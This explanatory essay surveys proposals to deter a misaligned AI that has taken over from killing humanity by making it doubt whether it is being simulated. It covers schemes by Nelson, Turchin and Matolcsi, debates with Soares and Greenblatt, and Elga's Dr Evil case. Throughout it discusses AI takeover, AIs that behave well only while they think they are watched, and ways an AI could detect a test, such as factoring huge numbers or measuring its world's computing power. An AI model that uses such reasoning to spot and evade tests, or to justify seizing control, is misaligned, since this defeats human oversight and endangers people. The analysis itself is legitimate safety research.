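One participant had already argued against *The Reverse Basilisk* in 2022. This critic accepted that an AI could spare people so easily that even a one in 100,000 chance of something really bad happening to it would be enough to make it do so. But the critic gave only about a 3 per cent probability that an AI would think it faced such a risk, and most of that came from considerations other than simulated tests. Both sides therefore accept that a small risk could change an AI's behaviour, but they disagree about what the AI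 would believe.

The AI would also have to take the argument seriously. When someone asked whether the first AI capable of a takeover would reason like this, the post's author answered "probably yes" for something like a large language model, but admitted not knowing about AIs in general. *The Reverse Basilisk* ends with an appeal to any AI that comes across it. A model trained on internet text has probably read the argument, but it would not necessarily act on it.

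### Refusing to update

An AI that took over the solar system might find evidence that its world is real. *Alignment by default* argues that the AI would refuse to lower its credence that it is being simulated in response. A tester wants to know how the AI will behave after its release. If the AI is merciful only while it suspects a test, it will become dangerous once it finds evidence that it is free, so the tester should fail any AI that such evidence would persuade. The AI can foresee this and commit in advance to ignoring the evidence. The paper adds that the AI's thoughts are physical computations, which simulators could inspect later, so even considering the evidence might be too risky. The simulation might then not need to be good, because the AI would never examine it.

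Taken literally, this means refusing to believe what the evidence supports, and it is hard to see why the AI would do that. Suppose it starts with a credence of one in a million that it is in a test of mercy, then observes something 10,000 times more likely in base reality than in such a test. By Bayes' rule, its credence falls to about one in 10 billion, which is below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so destroying humanity becomes the better choice. The AI would gain nothing by keeping its old credence, because a tester's distrust gives it reason to worry only in proportion to its credence that there is a tester, which the evidence has lowered.

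It is easier to defend a refusal to look for evidence. Free information can't normally make an expected-value reasoner worse off in expectation, because the reasoner can always disregard it. But the information isn't free if simulators punish the search. Let j be the AI's credence in simulators who would shut it down merely for checking whether its world is real. If the world does turn out to be real, checking gains the AI at most c, the value of what it would otherwise have left to people. So it should not check if

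j × G > r × c

With G near 1 and c at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, j must be above roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This does not beg the question, but it needs a further assumption about simulators. Simulators who punish killing are easier to imagine than simulators who read an AI's thoughts and punish curiosity, so j may be much smaller than s. The AI also couldn't avoid evidence altogether, because it needs accurate physics and astronomy to build a Dyson shell and would have learned much of both before it thought of avoiding evidence.

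The AI might instead update on the evidence but spare people anyway, because it had earlier adopted a policy of sparing them whatever it found. Before the evidence arrives, this policy has a higher expected value than sparing them only until the world proves real, provided s × G exceeds r × c and the simulators can tell the two policies apart. Once the evidence shows that the world is real, the same expected-value reasoning favors breaking the policy. It would therefore work only for an AI that could bind itself, or that keeps to a good plan even when doing so no longer benefits it.

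Simulators would also need a way to tell the policies apart. If they can fake convincing evidence that the world is real, an AI in a simulation might well see such evidence, so seeing it should hardly lower the AI's credence that it is simulated, and refusing to lower that credence would make little difference. If they can't fake it, no simulated AI ever sees it, and the simulators can learn how the AI would respond only by studying its program or its reasoning. Simulators who can do that may not need to put the AI in a simulated world at all.

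### Whether able simulators would need the test

The critic who took part in both discussions had made a general objection based on this point in 2022. Reality is consistent in enormous detail, and a superintelligence would notice far more of that detail than people do, so fooling it would take great intelligence. But a creator that intelligent would have better ways to find out whether an AI was aligned. It could read the AI's source code, which is safe to study as long as nobody runs it, or write a program whose behaviour it could prove from the start. Only creators who could barely build a superintelligence would want such a crude test, and they couldn't make it convincing. The AI would work this out and think it very unlikely that it was in such a test.

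Another commenter made the point by imagining that the AI examines itself, finds its own design "a horrible mess", and concludes that its maker was not clever enough to have made the world it sees.

The critic's argument assumes that a civilisation able to build a convincing world can also verify an AI without running it. One reply was that these are different skills, and a civilisation might be much better at the first. The person who replied thought this unlikely but saw no reason to rule it out, and gave an example in which deceiving the AI takes less computation than detecting the deception. In the example, a simulation behaves correctly except for an error that appears only at some very distant digit of pi. However intelligent the AI is, it has to calculate every digit up to that point to find the error. *Alignment by default* later added that people might build one AI to generate realistic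 simulations and use them to test others, so the testers would not have to be so clever themselves.

Someone else appealed to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given interesting behaviour. The critic had anticipated this, arguing that a competent programmer only needs to choose a program that is easy to analyse, not to analyse every possible one, just as a mathematician who has a proof of a theorem has no doubts about it. This answers the appeal to Rice's theorem but narrows the objection. The critic conceded that the behaviour of some programs can be discovered only by running them, and that a superintelligence might have to deal with such a program written by somebody else.

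Simulators may well be interested in AIs they did not write. *Our Reality* proposes that our universe is a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal. The maximiser expects to meet rivals as it expands through space, so it simulates many worlds in which life evolves and builds a superintelligence, to learn what kinds of rival tend to arise. It has no source code to read, because it doesn't yet know which AIs exist, and it saves computing power by leaving out most of the cosmic detail. The critic's dilemma doesn't apply to a simulator like this, but the simulator has no obvious interest in whether the AIs it studies are merciful. Unless it rewards mercy for some other reason, the AI's credence in such a simulator adds nothing to s.

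The critic's objection gives an AI good reason to doubt that its own makers are testing it in a fully simulated universe, but it is less clear that the objection can bring s below the required level. If the AI's only loss is the sunlight and G is near 1, the objection would have to reduce the AI's credence in a test of mercy to less than one part in two billion. The critic claims only that sufficiently intelligent AIs "almost certainly" would not run programs to find out how those programs behave, and much of the argument concerns what far more advanced civilisations would find easy.

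The objection also applies only to simulators who want to learn something. A civilisation that simulated AIs to influence how other AIs behave, as in Nelson's scheme, would have a reason to run the simulations even if it already knew what every AI in them would do.

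## Promising to simulate and reward an AI that spares humanity

Under anthropic capture, an AI has to guess what unknown simulators want. Several writers have proposed making it a promise instead. If people succeed in building a safe superintelligence, their descendants should have the computing power to simulate AIs that seize power. People can announce now that they will reward the simulated AIs that spare humanity. A misaligned AI in base reality could read the announcement and would have to wonder whether it was in one of those simulations.

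By the time people can keep this promise, they already have a safe AI, so keeping it doesn't make them safer. If the promise helps anyone, it helps people in worlds where the attempt to build a safe AI failed. Most of the objections arise because those who would have to keep the promise wouldn't benefit from it.

### Alice, Bob and a coin

Nelson worked out the scheme in 2007 as a puzzle, in a draft on the same blog as *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them is a super-genius who will succeed, and the other is an ordinary genius who will build a dangerous AI by mistake. Nobody can tell which is which until it is too late. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives humanity an even chance, and the puzzle is how to do better.

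The dangerous AI is a version of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. At each step it receives a reward of 0 or 1, and it tries to collect as much as possible. It explains its observations by looking for computer programs that would produce them, and it treats shorter programs as more likely. Left to itself, it would trick people into building robots to hold down its reward button forever, then jail or kill anyone who might dismantle the robots.

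Suppose Alice is the super-genius. In Nelson's solution, she announces before the toss what her friendly AI will do if she wins. (Bob can make the same announcement, since nobody knows which of them is the super-genius.) The friendly AI will build the AI that Bob would have built and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. The friendly AI will switch that AI off unless that AI leaves people their autonomy. The friendly AI will also stay simple enough for the other AI to predict.

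Whoever wins the toss, the dangerous AI comes into existence with the same inputs, so it has the same beliefs and acts in the same way. It has two good explanations of those inputs. They agree about the world up to the toss, and differ mainly in where they place the AI in history: it is the first powerful AI if Bob won and the second if Alice did. If the two explanations take L(Bob) and L(Alice) bits to write down, then

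log₂ P(Alice won) − log₂ P(Bob won) = L(Bob) − L(Alice)

Nelson gives this AI the same payoffs as in the earlier worked example, so it spares humanity once its credence that Alice won passes 0.001. Since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001, the program for the Alice explanation can be up to about 10 bits longer than the program for the Bob explanation. Replacing "first" with "second" should take fewer bits than that. If so, people survive even when Bob wins, and the chance of some kind of friendly outcome rises from a half to nearly one.

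The weak point is the requirement that the friendly AI be predictable. Nelson's dangerous AI assigns no reward to any future it cannot compute. If it expected Alice's AI to build a successor too complicated to predict, it would ignore the world where Alice won and act as though Bob had won. Nelson at first treated this as a quirk of one design, but he gave it more weight in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Most good futures contain computers at least as powerful as the AI, so AIXI-tl would have trouble conceiving of many of the simulations meant to deter it. The puzzle shows how a promise could influence an AI that reasons about its place in history, but the AI in Nelson's own example might not be able to reason that way.

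### Promises and letters

Alice's friendly AI can reconstruct exactly what Bob would have built, but people today don't know which AI might take over or what offer would sway it. Nelson's answer was the Open Promise, which commits people to keeping a promise whose wording they don't yet know. After building a friendly AI, they will ask it to consider all the promises they could have made earlier, choose the best, and help them keep it. An eligible promise must require no preparation now, take no more than about 0.00001 of their later resources, and not require anyone to do anything they consider blatantly unethical. Committing to it must also improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, for example by cutting the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent. If no promise meets these conditions, they don't have to do anything.

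A sufficiently intelligent AI could respond to a promise that nobody had put into words by working out which promise the friendly AI would choose and acting on it as if someone had made it.

Turchin (2021) points out in *Message to Any Future AI* that the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will ever have access to a friendly AI, that the friendly AI will be able to model it, or that anyone will build a friendly AI at all. Turchin prefers to write to the AI directly. He assumes that an AI interested in improving itself will read what people have written about AI self-improvement, and he worries that much of this literature, taken literally, recommends seizing the world. His message gives the AI about 40 independent arguments for keeping people alive.

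Some of these are what Turchin calls Easter eggs, messages that make an AI uncertain about the reality it lives in. The AI might suspect that its benevolence is being tested in nested simulations, and that it can never be sure it has reached the top level. Turchin's argument therefore does not depend on anyone keeping Nelson's promise, but the AI again has to guess what its possible observers want. Besides sparing humanity, Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on imitating a benevolent AI, which for an AI controlling a galaxy would mean the energy of about 100,000 stars. He estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by about one per cent.

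Turchin also replies to the symmetry objection by arguing that killing humanity is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. This gives the AI a good reason to delay, but not to spare people permanently, and the argument would not help against simulators who penalised the delay itself.

One can also describe Nelson's bargain without simulations, as acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on what it predicts the other will do. People who have built a safe AI predict that a misaligned AI elsewhere would spare Earth if it expected a reward, and the misaligned AI predicts that such people would reward it. Each side gives up something in a world it controls in return for something it wants in a world it doesn't control. Nelson had moved towards this view by 2012. One failure he listed was that people might offer an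 AI less than it would lose by doing what they asked, in which case, he wrote, "we will be unable to cooperate at all".

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) gives the most detailed version of the scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He supposes that people build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and that they spread through a large part of the universe. They then simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. These simulations only need to fool an AI that has just become capable of taking over the world and has not had time to build far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, people could use physical planets under a false sky and let life evolve there until it built an AI.

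When an AI takes over in one of these worlds, the simulators watch whether it does the following, in this order:

1. It stabilises the world and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does not harm people.
2. It changes its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. People must be able to live there freely for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as it must to stop them destroying themselves with new technology.
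3. Only then does it make itself much more intelligent, or try to find out whether it is in a simulation.

If the AI follows these steps, the simulators check its work using their own superintelligence, reveal themselves, and give it ten planets in the real universe. It can do what it likes with them, subject to rules against torturing sentient beings. If it harms people, or starts testing its world before it has changed its code, the simulators stop it. It loses the planets but suffers no further punishment, and they may let it keep running on a server.

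The order of the steps addresses a difficulty in *Alignment by default*. An AI that adopts a policy of mercy while unsure whether it is simulated has reason to drop that policy once it learns the world is real, unless it can bind itself. Matolcsi's proposal rewards the AI only if it binds itself by changing its code. The AI is then free to colonise the rest of the universe. As it spreads, it will grow more confident that nobody is simulating so much space, but by then it can no longer respond by harming people. Building very intelligent successors or starting large-scale space colonisation before changing its code counts as a test of the simulation, and so does any computation chosen because simulating it would take a lot of computing power.

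This would require the AI to do what its makers failed to do: set the goals of a powerful AI reliably and permanently. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks this would be little extra work for the AI, because it would have to solve the same problem anyway before it could safely build successors.

He also proposes varying the reward according to what the AI does. An AI that killed people while taking over would lose part of the reward in proportion to the number it killed. It would still get two planets if it left only some people alive but permanently free, or if it kept people only as uploads and the simulators were satisfied that the uploads were conscious. It would get ten more planets for improving Earth in ways that the inhabitants did not really object to.

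These deductions would do little to limit violence during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might improve its chance of controlling the universe by using weapons of mass destruction, and Matolcsi accepts that losing a few planets from its reward would not stop it. The offer also risks encouraging AIs to seize power to collect the reward. He therefore promises at least as large a reward to any simulated AI that could have schemed but chose to let its makers align it. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before training changed its values, and reward that copy.

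An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, might agree to give up more. Matolcsi proposed guaranteeing its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. If it only spared people, its chance of survival would be 50 per cent, and if it did neither, at most 25 per cent. He later agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail, because other simulators could make such an AI similar offers.

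### What the price has to be

The calculation is easiest for an AI with a linear goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because each planet is worth the same to it. Let p be its credence that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. If it is, sparing humanity earns it ten planets. If it isn't, sparing humanity costs it one. It should spare humanity if

10p > 1 − p

which means 11p > 1, or p > 1/11, about 9 per cent. In the decision rule, s is p, G is ten planets, c is one planet and k is zero. The reward and the cost are both in real planets, so the AI does not have to compare a simulated reward with what it could get in base reality. For a reward of N planets the threshold is 1/(N + 1), and the simulators can lower it by paying more. An AI that cared about delay would need a larger payment, and Matolcsi thinks that a fraction of one ten-millionth of humanity's resources would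 cover it.

The AI's credence also depends on how often people succeed. Suppose that they succeed in a fraction q of worlds, that an AI takes over in the rest, and that each successful civilisation runs m simulations of a takeover. Counting AIs in this position gives

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

In an example from Matolcsi's comments, people succeed half the time and run two simulations each time they do, so p is 2/3. If they succeeded in only one world in a hundred and ran ten simulations each time, p would be 0.0917, just above the threshold of 0.0909.

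Putting this value of p into the rule for a reward of N planets turns it into

N × m × q > 1 − q

Only the total reward, N × m, now appears on the human side. One simulation that gives the AI 100 planets has the same effect as ten that give it ten each. Soares and others therefore objected that the number of simulations is irrelevant to the argument. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises expected value. He would still run many simulations, because a different kind of AI might respond to the thought that it was probably in one.

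A commenter pointed out that the AI could also run simulations after its takeover, to reassure its younger self that it was free to do as it liked. People might then get only what ordinary bargaining would give them, a share of the universe roughly in line with their chance of winning. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the estimates of deaths from an AI takeover, replied that a share of one in 100 million would probably be enough to keep people alive.

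The inequality also shows that the scheme creates no extra planets. The left side is the average number of planets that successful civilisations give away, and the right side is the average number that AIs give up. Across all the worlds, people must give away more planets than they save. Matolcsi says that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs, should reject the deal. The deal makes sense for people who would give ten distant planets to save one that has their friends and their friends' children on it.

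### Who would pay

Two years earlier, Soares, writing as So8res, had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* against the hope that cleverly designed AIs would cooperate with people. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. An agent that treats its choice as something others may already have predicted leaves the second box. Soares then imagines someone who fills both boxes without making a prediction, and the same agent takes both. He argues that the agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and that the same will be true of an AI that wants paperclips.

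Matolcsi agrees, and proposes offering the AI more paperclips. He also accepts Soares's arguments against several weaker schemes. He agrees that people cannot get half the universe from an AI by offering less than half, that they cannot reward it with resources it gave them, and that they should not threaten it with torture. In his proposal, people ask for one planet and offer more than one in return, using resources from worlds where they solved alignment themselves. Soares discussed this version in the comments on his own post and grudgingly allowed that it might work, but he raised three objections.

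Soares's main objection is that humanity may survive too rarely to compensate AIs for sparing it where it would otherwise have died. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and less likely outcomes happen in branches with less weight. Someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance without thinking that it survives in 20 per cent of branches, just as someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi may think it equally likely to be odd or even, although it is the same digit in every branch. If people could survive only through 75 lucky events, each with even odds, the surviving branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, about 3 in 10²³. Soares chose 75 because with any more, the survivors could not secure even one star for people in the other branches by offering their entire universe.

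Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so nearly fixed. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off today. A civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could keep the promise, as long as it resembled ours closely enough for a promise made here to be evidence of what it would do. Greenblatt supported him with an argument about Soares. Whether someone like Soares is born depends on a small amount of quantum chance at conception. Even if his life's work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by only one in 10 billion, that quantum chance shifts the weight of the surviving branches by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that if nothing in the past few decades could have made a bigger difference than that, Soares would save more lives by buying mosquito nets than by working on AI safety.

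In reply, Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago. He guessed that they would not be enough if they started now, though he had not thought about it in detail. He was much more confident that they would not be enough for people already facing an AI's factories. Starting further back adds survivors, but it also adds doomed civilisations for them to rescue and weakens the survivors' ties to any particular one.

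Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could deal with this by insuring one another. Before a civilisation learns how competent it is, it has reason to join others in the same position and promise part of its resources to the ones that fail. Suppose that one in a thousand civilisations keeps control of its universe and gives away a thousandth of it. Each AI that defeated its makers could then expect about a millionth of a universe for sparing them. That is a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate of what the AI would lose from a year's delay.

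Soares answered that a competent civilisation could see that ours was a bad risk, and that nobody shares health insurance with a lifelong smoker who has a tumour the size of a grapefruit. Greenblatt replied that everyone might still want to join at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. They also disagreed about how correlated civilisations' failures would be. Soares gave considerable weight to the possibility that alignment is so hard that almost every civilisation like ours fails, which a pool cannot insure against. He thought that if people survived, it was more likely to be because of aliens' kindness than because of insurance. Greenblatt agreed about kindness, but guessed that insurance still had about a 35 per cent chance of mattering, or 20 per cent on Soares's more pessimistic view of the risk.

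The next objection is that the survivors would not know what to offer. One misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and people who had avoided both could not tell which had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answers that simulators don't need to know. They create a misaligned AI, see what it wants, and reward it with that. If they choose AIs at random from the kinds that people tend to build, they reward each goal about as often as it occurs. If a goal turns up in one world in a hundred, one simulation in a hundred would contain an AI with that goal, so such an AI would have the same odds of being in a simulation as if every AI wanted paperclips.

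Soares then argued that simulators would spend much of their effort on AIs and histories that never occur in base reality, so the worlds that do occur would be rare among the simulations. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be no better than the simulators at telling which histories were real. Soares gave up the point while the two were drafting a $100 bet for judges to settle. He accepted that simulators could wait until real aliens nearby were about to release a misaligned AI, and use that AI instead of guessing. He still thought it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented world. His concession makes the scheme more plausible in a universe that has such aliens, but the scheme would save people on Earth only if aliens elsewhere did the same for us.

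Soares also suspects that people who have won will have better uses for their planets. He guesses that one large universe is worth more than two small ones, partly because people have more fun together than apart. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree to the payment. Even a small group of people who remember being afraid of AI could pay from their own share of the universe, if they have one. He finds the objection strange from someone who warns parents that AI will probably kill their children. He writes that if a billionth of humanity's future wealth could greatly reduce that risk, those who would rather keep the wealth should say so.

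The commenter habryka objected that anyone could win an argument by promising to run simulations. He could, for example, promise to simulate millions of early Earths where nobody dies, then announce that humanity will not go extinct because most people are in those simulations. Greenblatt replied that simulating people who survive does nothing for those in base reality, whereas the prospect of a reward might change how an AI treats them.

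### Whether the winners would keep the promise

By the time people can run the simulations, it will be too late to influence the AI they wanted to deter. Either it took over in some other world and has already made its choice, or it never existed. Giving the reward will seem a waste unless they think, as Soares's agents do, that the AI's choice depended on its prediction of whether they would give it. Greenblatt argued that an AI has to decide early on whether to spare people, when it may still be poor at predicting what a distant civilisation will do. If its choice doesn't depend on whether that civilisation will reward it, the civilisation has no reason to do so, and the AI may realise this too.

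It would help if people today could bind future people to the promise, but the commenter Wei Dai saw no way to do that. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult ignores. Matolcsi answered that he was asking for only about one part in 100 million of the money, and that a rich adult would probably honour that. Wei Dai was not persuaded, because he thought an extra dollar means little to a rich person today only because there are so few good ways to spend it. Future people who can turn every planet into something they value might, in his view, feel the loss of each one.

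Another participant noted that an AI unsure whether people will keep their promise can still assign a 50 per cent chance that they will, which may be enough for it to spare humanity. The formula above supports this. If people succeed in half of all worlds and would then run two simulations, an AI that gives them a 50 per cent chance of keeping the promise has a p of 1/2, well over 1/11. It would stop sparing humanity only if it put that chance below 5 per cent.

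Nelson's 2012 list includes the same worry, which he called a credibility gap. People might no longer want to keep the promise, or might keep it in whatever way was most convenient if the wording was vague. The Open Promise is especially vulnerable to this because it has no wording at all. Nelson also considered the opposite case, in which a friendly AI's reasoning leads it to run the simulations whether or not anyone promised them, and even if people would rather it didn't. The promise would then be unnecessary.

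Making a promise too binding is risky. One commenter advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme after building a safe AI, because acausal trade might expose people to blackmail by agents they have never met. Matolcsi wanted a firmer commitment because he expected his future self, safe among his friends, to see no point in giving away ten good planets, and he worried that careful thought might by then have turned him into a total utilitarian. He eventually agreed that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to handle blackmail. He still promised that, if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how scary the situation had been.

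*Honorable AI* proposes a deal in which the AI makes the promise. People who think they are about to lose control of the world tell an AI so, and offer it half the universe if it promises to prevent anyone from building another advanced AI for 1,000 years. Once it promises, they give it the means to act. The deal doesn't rely on the goodwill of distant descendants, but people have to give the AI real power before they know whether it will keep its word. Matolcsi's scheme never requires people to release an AI because it made a promise, since the offer is for an AI that has already taken over. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to Matolcsi's post in February 2026, including one who asked whether AIs that seek reward would respond to such distant incentives.

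### The minds inside the simulations

To keep the promise, people would have to create worlds in which AIs overthrow civilisations, many of them violently. Nelson's Open Promise lets people refuse to do anything they find blatantly unethical, and in his later list he acknowledged that future rules against creating minds might forbid the scheme. He also warned that a simulated AI might escape and cause a catastrophe in its simulators' world.

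Matolcsi's rule is that every being in the simulations should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to have no experiences at all, or to be actors from outside who have agreed to take part. If an AI could notice the difference, real minds would have to live in the simulation, and he would give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He is less sure whether tampering with a simulated AI's reasoning would be acceptable. For example, the simulators could make it underestimate humanity's chance of solving alignment, so that an AI in base reality could not trust its own low estimate.

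The AI itself cannot be an actor, because if people refused on principle to simulate conscious AIs, any conscious AI could conclude that its world was real. The scheme therefore requires people to create AIs that may be able to suffer, and Matolcsi thinks people would owe something even to AIs that refused the deal. Suppose an AI is permanently miserable but still wants to go on existing to make paperclips. By the same reasoning, it could infer that people with Matolcsi's principles would never have created it in a simulation, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather leave this gap in the scheme than create such an AI.

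Some AIs would also want things that decent people could not give them. Giving ten planets to an AI that enjoyed cruelty would be an atrocity, so Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI valued as much. An AI that loved fox-hunting might accept 30 planets stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing. He concedes that no bargain may be possible with some other AIs, and an AI that foresaw this would have nothing to gain from sparing humanity.

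Greenblatt suggested avoiding many of these problems by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it, and rewarding it based on the prediction. An AI that reasons like Soares's agents would respond the same way to either method. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without in effect creating it. He also wanted the offer to influence AIs that would take seriously the possibility that they are in a simulation but would never trade with someone they could not meet.

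## Whether the AI could tell that its world is real

An AI that was certain its world was base reality would have no reason to care what simulators want. How much it should doubt that its world is base reality depends on what it can observe, and on what it should believe if its observations would be the same in a simulation. Philosophers have debated the second question mostly through a story in Elga's 2004 paper, which also contains the example of O'Leary and his car.

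### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never deceives anyone, sends him a message telling him that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

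Elga thinks Dr Evil can't know from his memories whether he is Dr Evil or Dup. He remembers growing up as a young mastermind, but Dup remembers the same childhood without having had it. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should give each possibility a credence of exactly one half. Even if he doesn't care what happens to a copy, he should surrender, because his plans are not worth that risk of being tortured himself.

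Elga supports the exact figure with a story about a man called Al. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him overnight and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. They will duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, he might be Al after heads (HA), the duplicate after heads (HD), Al after tails (TA) or the duplicate after tails (TD). Elga makes three claims about what his credences should be:

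P(heads) = 0.1

P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1

P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1

The top line holds because waking up gives Al no evidence about the coin, and the middle line holds because the toss has no bearing on who he is. To defend the bottom line, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Whoever wakes knows about this arrangement. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin since the night before, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be relieved to have made it through the night, but the duplicate would feel the same relief.

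The middle and bottom lines can both be true only if TA and TD are equal, so each is 0.45. HA must then be 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

Dr Evil knows that Dup exists because the Force told him, but a misaligned AI could only estimate how likely it is that anyone simulates AIs like itself. If it gives 2 per cent credence to a world that contains one perfect simulated duplicate of it, Elga's principle divides that credence equally between the original and the duplicate, so its credence that it is the duplicate is 1 per cent. The principle applies only to duplicates in the same possible world. It doesn't cover Nelson's coin puzzle, because Alice wins in one world and Bob in another, and the dangerous AI has to compare the two worlds as it would any two theories. If a quantum event decides the toss and both outcomes occur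 in different branches of reality, the two AIs share a world, but giving them equal credence would ignore how much weight each branch has.

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. He should then think he is probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture if they don't surrender, and Dr Evil could respond with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

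In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq raised the idea that humanity could be in a similar race with a victorious AI that runs simulations to reassure its younger self. If people succeed in a small fraction q of worlds and run m simulations in each, the AI wins in most worlds, so it needs only about m × q / t simulations in each to reduce its younger self's credence that it is in a simulation run by people to t. For example, if people succeed in one world in a hundred and run 1,000 simulations in each, the AI can reduce that credence to one in a thousand by running about 10,000 simulations in each world where it wins. Matolcsi replied that running simulations probably takes few resources. The AI would also have to offer the simulated AIs larger rewards than people do, which he thinks would be hard because some people would give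 up far more than one planet to save Earth.

### Objections to equal credence

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats ignorance as if it were a known risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has similarly good reason to give a specific probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr Evil's uncertainty about who he is resembles the nuclear case, and represents it with a range of probabilities. Dr Evil should give the same range to being himself and to being Dup, but that range could be 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

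Weatherson uses a horse race to explain where Elga's argument fails. Jane knows that Mack chose which of six horses to bet on by rolling a fair die. She gives each number on the die a probability of one in six, but she knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on the winning horse's number. Her probability for the die should now be as vague as her opinion of the horses. Similarly, if only one man wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no exact probability for being Al, he no longer has one for heads, and the final line of Elga's argument fails. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue that Elga's claim about the same case is justified only if one already accepts equal credence, and that his argument is therefore circular.

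Equal credence also leads to paradox if there are infinitely many duplicates. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and numbered them all. She must give the same credence to having each number, and that credence can only be zero. She is certain that she has some number, so her credences should add up to one, but they add up to zero. Weatherson admits that this doesn't refute Elga, because some probability theorists are willing to accept such sums. This version of the paradox would affect an AI only if it thought it might have infinitely many simulated duplicates.

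Some philosophers also deny that Dr Evil and Dup have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. The real Dr Evil may know that he is on the moon, but Dup can't, because he isn't there. An AI in base reality could likewise have better evidence than its simulated duplicate, even if everything looked the same to both. But the duplicate would claim to have the same evidence, and an AI that wasn't certain of Williamson's theory would still have some reason to doubt that its world was real.

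None of these objections shows that an AI should be certain its world is real. But if Weatherson is right, the AI may be unable to calculate whether to spare humanity. With Nelson's payoffs and no simulators who penalise sparing, sparing humanity is worth 0.999 to the AI and destroying it is worth 1 − s. If s could be anything from 0 to 0.5, destroying humanity is worth between 0.5 and 1. That range includes 0.999, so the AI can't tell which choice is better. It would spare people if it compared the lowest value each choice could have, but not if it compared the highest. To narrow the range, it would have to look for evidence about its world.

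### Signs of a real world

Elga's principle applies only to situations that an agent can't tell apart. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could easily tell reality from any simulation its makers might build. Their argument appears in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to a proposal they have heard from AI researchers, including some with power at AI companies. Under the proposal, developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times, so that when it reached the real world, it would suspect another simulation and behave. The AI in *The Reverse Basilisk* has the kind of doubt this training is meant to produce.

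The AI could check whether its world contains anything that explains its existence. The real world contains evolved primates, factories and data centres, which together could plausibly have produced it. Nothing in the computer game Minecraft could have produced an AI or the people who wrote the game. An AI that grew up in Minecraft might also wonder why some signs there are in English.

The AI could also measure how much computing power its world contains. A simulated environment is usually much smaller than the AI inside it, while reality contains far more computing power than the AI needs. The AI could test this by asking for the factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. Finding the factors takes an enormous amount of computing, but the AI could check them with a single multiplication, so it would detect a wrong answer from simulators who lacked the computing power.

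People's reactions to the AI's actions would also be hard to fake. If the AI makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day. It is easy to generate a billion stupid trades, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is implausibly hard to generate a billion that look like human beings responding to a superintelligence.

Finally, the laws of physics are simple, and they apply to the AI's own hardware too. A computer game has many arbitrary rules, and the AI inside it runs on a machine that doesn't exist in the game. The real world would be the first place the AI had seen that didn't look like a game with an AI added to it.

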